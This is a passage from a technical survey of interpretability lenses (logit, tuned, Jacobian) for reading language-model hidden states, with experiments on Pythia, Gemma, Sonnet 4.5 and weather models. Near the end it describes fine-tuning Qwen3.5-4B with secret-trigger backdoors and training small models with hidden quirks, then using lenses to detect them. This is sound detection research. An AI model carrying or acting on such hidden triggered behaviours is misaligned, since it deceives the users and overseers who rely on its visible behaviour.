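Squared error counts every direction equally, including those that hardly affect the output. In the three-dimensional version of the example, the early state contains no information about the question axis that the late layer adds. The best map still recovers the city perfectly, but it explains only 18% of the variation in the late states. If the unembedding doesn't use the question axis, the predictions are exactly right despite the poor score. A map can also score well by fitting a few high-variance directions, yet predict the wrong next word because it misses a small direction that determines it.

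### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues avoid this problem by judging the map on its predictions. Their tuned lens applies a matrix and an offset, then the model's own final normalisation and unembedding:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The pair (A_ℓ, b_ℓ) is called the translator for layer ℓ. The offset b_ℓ approximates the average of the later layers' writes, and the matrix A_ℓ corrects for drift. Training adjusts both to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's, while the model's weights stay fixed.

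Every translator starts as the identity, so the lens begins as a logit lens, and a weight penalty discourages large changes. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 66 million tokens in total. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on eight GPUs. Learning a new unembedding for each layer would be more flexible, but they found that this needed more training and often gave worse predictions. Each unembedding would also be far larger than a translator matrix, with 579 million entries in gpt-oss-120b compared with 8.3 million.

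The two parts of the translator do different things in the Paris example:

| Lens at the intermediate layer | Probability of Paris when the answer is Paris | Probability of Paris when the answer is Rome | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 12% | 12% | 1.10 bits |
| Best offset, no matrix | 50% | 50% | 0.47 bits |
| Quarter turn, no offset | 88% | 12% | 0 bits |

The offset alone removes 0.63 bits of error, more than half of the total, so a lens can improve greatly on the logit lens without having learned anything about the answer.

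### The original experiments

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. Its perplexity was lower than the logit lens's throughout the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and it varied less between models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens was also much less biased towards particular tokens. Some of the improvement in perplexity must come from removing this bias, and an offset alone could remove much of it. Belrose and colleagues define an offset-only lens as a step towards the full one, but their main plots compare only the logit lens and the full version.

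Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as translators trained on Vicuna itself. On web text, using the LLaMA translators raised the KL divergence by at most 0.3 bits per byte, and on chat data there was no significant difference. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a new Pythia lens trained with a different optimiser gave layer-by-layer results that correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 with those of the original lens. So the readings don't seem to depend much on the details of training.

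Belrose and colleagues also ran a causal test of whether the lens uses the same information as the model, since it could match the model's output without doing so. They searched for the direction whose removal from the hidden state changed the lens's output most, then for the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed each direction by setting the state's component along it to the average value. They then removed the same directions inside the model and let the later layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. Every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, since even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

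In a second test on Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues replaced the content along the ten most important directions with content from another text, then checked whether the lens's and the model's predictions changed in the same way. The changes agreed better at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

The tuned lens had mixed results in applications. When it was used to measure how many layers Pythia 12B needed to settle on an answer, that number correlated with how late in training the model had learned the example. The correlation was higher than with the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks (on one, 0.585 against −0.340). The tuned lens also detected prompts with an inserted instruction to give a wrong answer, almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. But a simpler detector, which measured how unusual the hidden state was at a single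 middle layer, did at least as well on all but one task.

### When the map supplies the answer

To name the capital of the country that contains Lyon, the Paris model first has to identify the country as France. Suppose the intermediate layer represents the country but not yet its capital, so that (0,2) means France and, for a question about Milan, (−2,0) means Italy. The later layer then turns France into Paris and Italy into Rome.

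The numbers are the same as before, so training can produce the same quarter turn, and the lens returns Paris with 88% probability. But the map now looks up the capital itself instead of translating an answer that was already there. Adding "France" to the vocabulary wouldn't reveal this step, because the model's final output gives France a low probability and training penalises the lens for giving it a higher one.

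Belrose and colleagues argue that training the lens on the model's own output, instead of on correct answers, does not push it to learn more than the model has learned. This should keep the lens from learning facts that the model hasn't. But the full model has learned the capital of France, and the loss trains the lens to produce it at every layer, including those before the lookup.

The causal test doesn't separate the two cases either. Removing the direction that distinguishes France from Italy leaves (−1,1) for both questions. The lens and the rest of the model both turn this into (1,1), which gives each city 50%. They agree perfectly because the model uses France to find Paris. A high causal correlation therefore shows that the lens relies on relevant information, but not what that information is.

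A real translator is large enough to store such lookups. With 2,880 dimensions, one matrix can send each of 200 country directions to its own capital, as long as the directions are linearly independent. Training may not produce these lookups, though, since questions about capitals are rare in ordinary text and the weight penalty favours small changes. Common word pairs are a more likely problem. At h_0, no layer has run yet and the hidden state is only the embedding of the current token, so if a tuned lens returns "Obama" there after "Barack", the name comes from the translator.

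The lens's accuracy at h_0 is therefore a useful baseline for every later layer. A stricter control for a particular kind of question would be to train the translator on text that mentions Paris and Rome but contains no statements about capitals. If the translator still returned Paris for the question about Lyon, the lookup probably happened in the model rather than in the translator. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly says that the tuned lens shows what a model is likely to predict more than what it is computing, and cites evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

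### Frequent tokens in early layers

The offset raises a different problem, because it is the same for every input. A lens that used only the offset, not the hidden state, would minimise its KL divergence by always returning the model's average prediction. The top token would then be the same common word or punctuation mark for every input, even if its probability was only about 5%.

Gupta and colleagues claim that early layers predict frequent tokens and later layers refine those predictions. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens make up more than 75% of the tuned lens's top predictions at the first layer, but only 33% of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those early predictions change by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model relies on token frequencies while it still has little information about the context.

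A lens that always returned the average prediction would score 100% on this measure, so 75% is between that and the final output's score. The result could mean that early layers promote frequent tokens. It could equally mean that early states contain little that an affine map can use to predict the next token, so the lens predicts frequent tokens by default. With the logit lens, which has no fitted parts, most of the top tokens in the same layers are rare. This isn't strong evidence against the claim that early layers promote frequent tokens, since the logit lens is unreliable there, but it means that the pattern depends on the fitted map.

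Gupta and colleagues considered this possibility and give three arguments against it:

- They trained every layer's translator with the same loss, but frequent tokens dominate only in early layers. This is also what we would expect if the lens were the source, because it needs the frequencies less as the hidden state becomes more informative.
- The tuned lens gives frequent tokens about the same average probability as the final layer does, so it doesn't inflate them. But training pushes the averages to match, and a lens that ignored its input would match them exactly.
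- They retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. It was still the second most common top token in early layers.

The retraining is the best of these controls, since a lens that had only learned how common "the" is should have lost most of that information. However, the retraining changed only one token. If frequent tokens have similar read-out directions, an offset that raises "of", "and" and the comma would also raise "the".

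Research on models' own output steps makes this plausible. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes earlier work in which a constant bias term in the prediction head moved the output towards word frequencies in the training text. It also refers to a single "unigram direction" that other researchers have removed to weaken this tendency. One constant vector can therefore favour many frequent tokens at once, though this research does not show that the tuned lens's offset does so.

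Measurements of the fitted maps don't settle the question either. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), translators trained on squared error improved on the identity map less in early layers than in late ones, in every model tested. The paper takes this to mean that the frame has turned further in late layers. But maps may also help less in early layers because the later content isn't there yet, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the matrix from that of the offset. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, suggests that offsets probably both align layers and encode general expectations about the task, and calls separating these two roles an open problem.

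Training one lens with only an offset and another with only a matrix would test this directly. If the offset-only lens was nearly as good as the full one at layer 1, we would learn little about that layer from the frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues didn't include this comparison in their controls.

The early readings also differ between models. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, trained tuned lenses on the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV. The tuned lens again had lower perplexity than the logit lens at each layer. In Mamba, however, the earliest layers gave the input token instead of a frequent one. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, but Gupta and colleagues found frequent tokens in the early layers of GPT2-XL, which also uses one matrix for both.

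Their evidence is better for another claim, that models first collect the possible answers to a multiple-choice question and then decide between them. They copied the hidden state from a question about whether a text was positive or negative into a question with the options A to D. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but at a later layer it answered "positive" or "negative". This experiment doesn't use a lens, and in three of the four models the change came at about the layer that the tuned lens had predicted. The prediction failed in Llama3-8B, partly because the lens ranked "neutral" among the top tokens even though it wasn't an option.

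### Image patches and LatentLens

Some models that accept images use a connector to turn each image patch into a vector for the language model's residual stream. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of reading these vectors as they pass through the layers. They gave GPT-5 the top five words for a patch and counted the patch as interpretable if GPT-5 judged at least one word to be related to the image. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators in 84% of cases.

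The tuned lens was hardly ever better than the logit lens:

| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B and SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B and DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

With OLMo-7B, the fitted maps improved the score in early layers but lowered it by 31 to 44 percentage points in layers 24 to 31. Krojer and colleagues note that starting the maps from the identity and penalising large weights should have prevented this drop.

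The training target may be part of the problem. The model learned to write captions from a loss that covered only the caption tokens, so nothing trained its output at the image patch positions. A tuned lens that matches this output perfectly could still give words unrelated to the image. The maps may also have fitted badly, since the training set had only about 1.15 million image positions. Measuring the KL divergence between the model's output and the lens's output on new images would distinguish these explanations. If it was low in the late layers, the lens would be correctly reproducing an uninformative output.

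LatentLens uses neither the unembedding nor a fitted map. It runs about three million short image descriptions through the language model and stores the hidden states of their words at eight layers. To interpret an image patch, it finds the stored states with the highest cosine similarity to the patch's representation and returns their words in context. For a patch showing part of a tower, it might return "clocks" from "stone tower with gold clocks". For an image containing the word "couch", the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word, while LatentLens returned "couch".

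The search covers all eight stored layers, so an image vector doesn't have to use the same coordinates as text at its own depth. At the input, image vectors were often closest to text states from layer 8 or 16. They also changed little as they passed through the model. Their cosine similarity to their input often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for text states it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4.

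The method always returns a nearest neighbour, so it could make almost anything look meaningful, but results from the connector's training suggest that it doesn't. Only 12% of patches counted as interpretable after 100 training steps, when the connector had learned very little, compared with 71% at the end. Even if an image vector is close to a text state, later layers may not use the two in the same way, and Krojer and colleagues say they didn't test this.

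### Weather models

Fitted maps also work on networks that don't process language. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) applied them to GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, which predict the weather 6 or 24 hours ahead, in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*. Each model has an encoder that turns weather data into internal vectors, a stack of 16 to 48 blocks that add to them, and a decoder that turns the final vectors into a forecast. For each depth, the researchers used squared error to train an affine map from the vectors there to the ones the decoder expects, then decoded the map's output.

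Without the maps, the decoded weather contained artefacts and impossibly large values, especially at early depths. The maps improved the forecasts at every depth, and the mapped forecasts got better with almost every additional block. The maps also made the covariance matrices at different depths much more alike, which Beylich and colleagues take as a sign that most of the drift is a change of basis. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they trained all the maps towards the same target. They also acknowledge that a few high-variance directions can dominate the comparison.

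Beylich and colleagues decoded the encoder's output before any block had run. For most variables in GraphCast, the resulting forecast had between 30% and 70% of the error of a forecast that assumes unchanged weather. They conclude that the encoder and decoder already produce much of the forecast.

But the fitted map may have produced some of the forecast itself, as with "Barack" at h_0. The encoder receives the weather at two successive times, and a linear map can extrapolate from the change between them. The map was trained to predict the model's finished internal state, so extrapolating would have reduced its training error. Fitting a similar map to the output of an encoder with random weights would show how much of the forecast linear regression can produce without the trained encoder.

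The same caution applies to their finding that all three models build the forecast from large scales to small ones. In GraphCast, early blocks changed the decoded weather over broad regions, and later blocks added finer detail. When a least-squares map can't predict fine detail, it returns a smooth average, much as a tuned lens with little information returns a common word. The earlier internal vectors may already contain the detail in a form that an affine map can't extract.

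## The Jacobian lens and average causal effect

A tuned lens is trained on the model's final predictions, so it may return Paris at a layer where the model has only computed the intermediate answer, France. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead measures how small changes to a layer's hidden state change the final hidden state. It averages these effects over many texts and uses the average to map the layer's hidden states to the final layer, without training on predictions. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One theory of consciousness describes a global workspace in the brain, a small store of information that many separate processes can read. The paper uses the lens to argue that language models have a counterpart, but the lens doesn't depend on that argument.

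### From slopes to a matrix

A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes, each measuring how much one output coordinate changes per unit of change in one input coordinate. Fernando and Guitchounts computed Jacobians for single layers, but a Jacobian can also cover many layers at once. In gpt-oss-120b, the Jacobian from layer 12 to the last hidden state is a 2,880 × 2,880 matrix. Multiplying it by a small change at layer 12 gives approximately the resulting change in the last hidden state.

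In the Paris example, the later layer turns (x, y) into (x, y) + F(x, y) = (y, −x). Raising y raises the first output by the same amount, and raising x lowers the second equally, so the Jacobian has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Multiplying the early Paris state (0, 2) by this matrix gives (2, 0), which the unembedding decodes as Paris with 88% probability. Procrustes and the tuned lens also found this quarter turn, but the Jacobian is computed from the layer itself, without any examples of final states.

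A real network isn't linear, so its Jacobian is different for every text and position. Gurnee and colleagues take the average

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)

over source positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 texts that resemble training data. Here h_(ℓ,t) is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, and L is the last layer. Positions before t don't matter because attention only looks backwards. The lens then puts J_ℓ in place of all the remaining layers:

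p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. The Jacobian lens gives each token a direction at layer ℓ, which is the token's row of W_U J_ℓ. In the example, the direction for Paris is (0,1) at the intermediate layer, while its read-out direction is (1,0).

A Jacobian describes the effect of a small change, but the lens multiplies it by the whole hidden state. The lens also has no offset for the part of the final hidden state that doesn't depend on h_ℓ. Neither matters for the linear layer in the example, but in a real model they mean that J_ℓ h_ℓ is not an estimate of the final hidden state. It is closer to a list of the words that the content of h_ℓ would, on average, make more likely.

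### Fitting the lens

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes slopes during training, can also compute J_ℓ:

1. Run the model on a text of 128 tokens and keep the hidden states at every layer and position.
2. Pick one coordinate of the last hidden state and add up its values over all positions. Backpropagate from this sum to get its slope with respect to every earlier hidden state.
3. Average these slopes over the positions at each layer, which gives one row of that layer's matrix. Repeat for every other coordinate.
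4. Average the matrices over all texts.

Each backward pass computes one row of every layer's Jacobian. For gpt-oss-120b, 1,000 texts would take 2.88 million passes, though they can run in batches. After that, reading a hidden state takes one extra matrix multiplication.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the published code sums the effects on later positions, as in step 2, whereas the formula averages them. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each text because their statistics are unusual. If all texts have the same length, the sum equals the average over all pairs of positions times a constant, which the normalisation removes. The sum still differs from averaging separately for each source position, because earlier source positions have more positions after them and so count for more.

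The lens doesn't seem very sensitive to such choices. Gurnee and colleagues got similar results when they counted only effects on the current position or held the attention weights fixed. With only 10 texts, the lens still beat the other two lenses in their tests. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model they studied most, they stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) suggests why the later positions matter so little. Most of the Jacobian's size is concentrated in a few pairs of positions, and a position's effect on itself is especially prominent in later layers.

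### Why France should stay France

In the earlier question about the capital of the country that contains Lyon, the two-dimensional model's intermediate state (0,2) means France. The Jacobian lens makes the same mistake as the tuned lens and returns Paris. This model only answers questions about capitals, so the lens averages over a single kind of context.

A language model uses the concept of France in many ways. Suppose a small push towards France raises the score of "Paris" by 1 in texts that ask for a capital, of "euro" by 1 in texts about currency, and of "France" by 1 wherever a country might come up. If these cases make up 2%, 2% and 20% of the texts, the average effects are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.20. The lens then ranks "France" first, even when it reads a hidden state from a question about capitals. Gurnee and colleagues describe this averaging as separating what the model is generally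 disposed to say from how it uses a concept in one context.

By contrast, training rewards the tuned lens for predicting "Paris", and one matrix is enough to do this. The matrix can use the part of the hidden state that represents France to raise the scores of everything French, and the part that represents "a capital city comes next" to raise the scores of all capitals, so the score for "Paris" goes up twice.

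But the Jacobian lens is also a single matrix, and its definition doesn't prevent it from combining clues in the same way. If questions about capitals dominated the 1,000 texts, it would also return Paris. Whether it still returns France in practice has to be tested.

### The three lenses compared

Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one prompt, the model has to identify Mars to answer "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color" in the earlier readable layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the same upper layers, but gave fragments such as "vah" below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks in some layers.

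They then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts: multi-step questions, associations, several languages, order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes planned in advance, and misspelled words. A lens counted as recovering a hidden step at rank k if the right word was among its top k tokens at any layer. The overall score combined the results for many values of k and would be 1 for a lens that always ranked the right word first.

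The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on multi-step questions and associations, and substantially on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes, where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. Counting a success at any layer puts the tuned lens at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it favours lenses whose readings change with depth. But a lens that repeats the answer at every layer would also fail to show a reader the hidden steps.

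Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the directions that each lens reads. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the hidden step changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. This difference is partly due to how the Jacobian lens is defined, since it picks directions by their average effect on the output. Their second test is more convincing because it requires a specific answer. They swapped the direction for one hidden step with the direction for another and checked whether the model gave the answer implied by the new step. In models of three sizes, it did so substantially more often with the Jacobian lens's directions.

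The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, and through most of the network it was even worse than the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a feature, since the lens isn't meant to anticipate the output. That is reasonable, but it means that a high KL divergence from the model's output, which indicates a bad fit in a tuned lens, can occur even when a Jacobian lens works as intended.

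How much the lenses agree depends on depth:

| Depth in Sonnet 4.5 | Agreement between the lenses |
|---|---|
| 0–33% | No two lenses agree on the top token, and none gives meaningful readings |
| About 38–58% | The Jacobian lens begins to return hidden steps, and the logit lens mostly doesn't |
| About 62–92% | The logit lens approaches the Jacobian lens, while the tuned lens keeps returning the eventual output |
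| Last few layers | All three return the next token |

In the first band, the tuned lens differs from the logit lens almost entirely in its offset. The Jacobian lens's directions there are nearly at right angles to those of the other two. This doesn't necessarily mean the frame has turned by 90°, because at these depths all the Jacobian lens's directions lie in a small part of the space. In the second band, the average cosine between a token's direction in the Jacobian lens and its read-out direction climbs from near 0 to about 0.7, an angle of about 45°. The readings still rarely agree, so a partial match between frames isn't enough for the logit lens to work.

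### Reading France and writing Paris

An outside experiment shows more directly that a word can have two useful directions at the same layer. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B-it, a Google model with 34 layers, five examples of countries with their capitals, followed by "France", and the model answered "Paris". They then tried to make it answer "Tokyo", either by pushing the hidden state at the last position towards Tokyo or by swapping France for Japan at the position of "France" and letting the model work out the capital.

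| Edit on questions about capitals | With the read-out direction | With the Jacobian lens's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Push the last position towards another capital | At least 90% success from layer 7 | At least 90% success from layer 28 |
| Swap the country at its own position, layer 20 | 2% success | 73% success |

A random edit of the same size as the Jacobian lens's swap succeeded at most 1% of the time. So at layer 20, later layers detect Japan along the Jacobian lens direction, and hardly at all along Japan's read-out direction. The push works with the read-out direction because the residual stream carries it to the unembedding almost unchanged, whether or not any later layer uses it.

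In Gemma, the average cosine between the two directions rose from 0.06 at layer 8 (87°) to 0.31 at layer 20 (72°), 0.51 at layer 27 (59°) and 0.79 at layer 33 (38°). In Sonnet 4.5, it had already reached about 0.7 at a relative depth similar to Gemma's layer 20. The comparison is rough because the averages cover different sets of tokens, but it suggests that the depth at which the logit lens becomes usable varies a lot between models. These angles describe how later layers read a concept. If the layers stretch the space as well as rotate it, earlier layers may write the concept along a different direction.

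A reading from the Jacobian lens doesn't prove that the model uses the concept at that position. Zahedi and colleagues also asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the lens found "Texas" both at the position of "Dallas" and at the last position. In such questions, swapping the state or country at the city's position could redirect the answer 92% to 98% of the time, but the model didn't use the state or country information at the last position. The lens is causal only on average, and the average includes many texts in which a concept matters more than in the one being read.

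### What the averaging removes

The swaps failed on two other tasks, giving a word's opposite and translating it into French. Swaps using either lens's directions worked no more than 7% of the time. Copying the whole hidden state from a prompt with the new word worked at least 80% of the time, so the hidden state contained the information even though the Jacobian lens didn't show it. At layer 4, the lens ranked a word only about 200th at the word's own position, whereas it ranked country names first or second from layer 1.

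Zahedi and colleagues think that having more meanings makes a word rank worse. Words with more senses in a dictionary database did rank worse, with rank correlations of 0.45 for opposites and 0.71 for translation. "Flat" has 24 senses in the database, and a push towards it may raise the scores of different words in a text about housing, music or tyres, whereas a push towards a name tends to have the same effect in any text.

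In the extreme case, effects can cancel completely. If the later layers of the Paris model rotated the state a quarter turn clockwise in half of all contexts and anticlockwise in the other half, the average Jacobian would be a matrix of zeros. The lens would then map every state to zero, even though the state determined the output in every context.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, turn this into a formula. For a direction v of length 1, the strength with which the lens passes it on is

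‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first factor is the average size of the final state's response to a push along v. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent that response is across later positions and across contexts. This identity holds for any network, so it isn't evidence that the surviving directions form a workspace. It does explain why the lens favours concepts like a document's topic, which has a similar effect at many later positions, over a word's part of speech, which matters only briefly.

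The formula doesn't include how much the hidden states vary along v, so a concept can be prominent in the lens and account for very little of the hidden state. When Gurnee and colleagues approximated hidden states by combining up to about 25 of the lens's directions, the combination never explained more than 10% of the variance. The lens misses most of what a layer holds, so a word's absence from its list is weak evidence that the layer doesn't represent it.

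Ostrow and colleagues also warn that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages. They compared the largest stretch factors of individual and average Jacobians in four open models and found clear differences. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, measured how the average shrinks with distance, on a scale where the identity matrix has size 1. In Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs its 48 layers four times, the average had size 1.24 one layer before the target. More than 48 layers before the target, its size was only 0.13 to 0.3, because the Jacobians of different texts were no longer similar.

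A weak average can still be useful. In the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B, Wang and Reid applied the lens 39 layers before the end. Its top token matched the model's final output only 2% of the time, but on a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, it recovered "Italy". A few directions seem to have the same effect in nearly every text, so averaging preserves them while almost everything else cancels. The riddle is only one prompt, though.

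### The average slope and the best linear fit

The least-squares map from the previous section, A = C_(Lℓ) C_ℓ⁻¹, also replaces the remaining layers with one matrix. If hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the two methods should give the same result. This follows from Stein's lemma, a theorem in statistics. For a Gaussian h and a smooth function g, it states that

average of ∂g/∂h = C_(gh) C_h⁻¹

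where C_(gh) contains the covariances between the outputs of g and the coordinates of h. The left side is the average Jacobian, and the right side is the matrix of the best linear fit.

The average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line can differ. Suppose a hidden state is a single number that is always −2 or 2, and the later layers round it to whichever is nearer. The output always equals the input, so the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. But pushing the state from 2 to 2.1 has no effect, because the later layers round it back to 2, so the average slope is 0. If the states instead followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, some would lie near zero, where a small push can flip the output from −2 to 2. Both slopes would then be about 0.8.

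Oskin compared the best linear fit with the average Jacobian for what single layers write to the residual stream in his 12-layer models. Their cosine was only 0.44 on real hidden states but 0.98 on artificial Gaussian states with the same mean and covariance, so almost all of the difference comes from the non-Gaussian shape of the real data. The 0.44 figure doesn't carry over directly to a whole Jacobian lens. A lens also includes what the residual stream carries past each layer, which both maps share and which would raise the cosine. But it also spans many layers, each of which adds its own non-linearity.

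Ostrow and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier work that treated the Jacobian lens as an approximate least-squares map, pointing to the few very large values in hidden states. Both results support treating the Jacobian lens and the fitted maps as different tools. The better choice depends on whether one wants to know what a state correlates with or what changing it would do.

Gurnee and colleagues also relied on Stein's lemma to build a lens for words that consist of several tokens, though they acknowledged that its assumptions don't hold exactly. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word. They averaged the hidden states just before it, subtracted the average for all other words, and multiplied by the inverse covariance. When the hidden steps were single tokens, this "template lens" recovered them about as well as the Jacobian lens.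 But like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer in early layers, as one would expect if the skipping comes from fitting to what the model goes on to say.

### Single tokens and early layers

The template lens exists because the ordinary Jacobian lens has only one direction per vocabulary token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives a token's score, apart from a scale factor, as the dot product of the hidden state with that token's direction, so a concept without its own token has no score. When a model considered blackmail, the lens could only show "black" and "ext", the first pieces of "blackmail" and probably "extortion". Longer words were also harder to swap. Exchanging the directions for "tch" and "beeth" wasn't enough to make a model treat Tchaikovsky as Beethoven, but exchanging the two templates changed the composer's nationality from Russian to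 German.

The lens also has trouble in roughly the first third of the model, where Gurnee and colleagues describe its readings as noisy and largely uninterpretable. These early layers may not yet hold concepts that the model could put into words. Another possible explanation is that their effects pass through the most remaining layers, and so have the most opportunity to differ between texts and cancel when averaged. The noise alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

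Results from Gemma give some evidence for the second explanation. In early layers, the lens failed to show many ordinary words at their own positions, but copying the state was enough to change the answer, so the information must have been present. The lens can work quite early where effects are consistent. For example, it ranked "Texas" highly at the position of "Dallas" from layer 6 of 34. The first third of layers is therefore a rule of thumb from Anthropic's models and not a fixed boundary.

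### A small margin on Minerva-7B

Gurnee and colleagues find the logit lens very useful and say that it captures much of the same content as the Jacobian lens, though less reliably in earlier layers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) found a similarly small difference between the two lenses in Minerva-7B-Instruct, an Italian model with 32 layers. Davide and Collovà paired each of 25 facts with a falsehood and presented the falsehood in five ways. One prompt asked how many litres of blood the liver filters each day, when the correct organ is the kidneys. They looked for cases in which the model accepted the falsehood although a lens ranked the true word highly.

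The Jacobian lens found 25 such cases and the logit lens 21. A difference of four is weak evidence about which lens is better. A close result was also more likely because Davide and Collovà looked at layers between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, almost exactly where the two lenses converged in Sonnet 4.5. They also fitted the Jacobian lens on only 100 texts, but that probably matters less, since Gurnee and colleagues saw an advantage with just 10.

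Removing the direction of the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of the 25 cases, while removing a random direction never did. Davide and Collovà say that directions from the plain unembedding are also suitable for this. Fitting a Jacobian lens may therefore bring little benefit in the late layers of an ordinary model. In Gemma, answers were typically readable with the Jacobian lens only a layer or two earlier than with the logit lens.

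### Looped transformers need nearer targets

In models that run the same layers repeatedly, the last hidden state can be too far away to serve as a target. When Wang and Reid fitted a lens from every layer of Ouro-2.6B to the end of its fourth loop, it returned punctuation throughout the first three loops. Separate lenses fitted to the end of each loop gave meaningful words from the second loop onwards, so the first lens had missed content that was present in the second and third loops.

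Distance wasn't the only reason the lens failed. It could carry "Italy" across 39 layers in Qwen3.6-27B, but not across 32 to 60 layers in Ouro when those layers crossed the boundary between two loops, even though the average Jacobian's overall fit there was similar or better. Ouro's training requires the unembedding to work at the end of every loop. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop translates its results into the read-out directions, and the next loop translates them back into the directions its middle layers use. Their evidence for the failure is again only the riddle about Italy, but it is consistent with the punctuation results.

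Huginn-0125 repeats a block of four layers, here 16 times, and its training doesn't require the intermediate states to be readable. The lens worked over about two repetitions, regardless of the target. Lenses fitted at different repetitions, at the same distance from their targets, had a cosine of 0.9991. This is good evidence that the frame is the same on each pass, as one would expect if the same weights process it. In such models, a drop in readability may reflect the distance to the target more than a change in what the layers contain.

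### Comparing fine-tuned models with their base

Researchers have also used the lens to study what fine-tuning changes. Petrowitsch and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B several backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. For each layer, they subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, extracted the directions fine-tuning had strengthened most, and decoded them into words. A good reading would include a word naming the hidden behaviour.

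The Jacobian lens gave the target word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did in 10 of 12 settings. But when all the layers were combined into one list, the Jacobian lens rarely ranked the target word higher than the logit lens did, because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers. Decoding differences between hidden states instead of weights gave mixed results.

A modified version, the J++-lens, improved the ranking of the weight differences in all 12 settings. It sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the eight averages with weights. This helps because a single average mixes positions where the model does very different things. However, its designers chose the weights so that the lens returns known hidden steps in a set of practice questions, so it no longer purely measures the model's response.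 It also uses a different backward pass, and Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test how much each change contributes to the improvement.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the quirk appeared about equally often. The Jacobian lens still revealed the quirk much more clearly with some methods than with others. The logit lens gave similar results, but this is weak evidence about which lens is better, because the score was the best of three layers, including the last, where the two lenses are the same.

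Studies like these often fit the lens on the base model and reuse it on the fine-tuned one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) does this with four versions of OLMo-3 7B and treats the readings as descriptive, not as evidence of what the models use. Reusing one lens means every version is measured the same way, but it assumes that fine-tuning hasn't changed how later layers respond to each direction. If a word drops out of the list after fine-tuning, the layer may have stopped representing it or may now represent it along another direction. Refitting the lens on each version and comparing the readings would help distinguish these cases.

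## Matching learned features across layers

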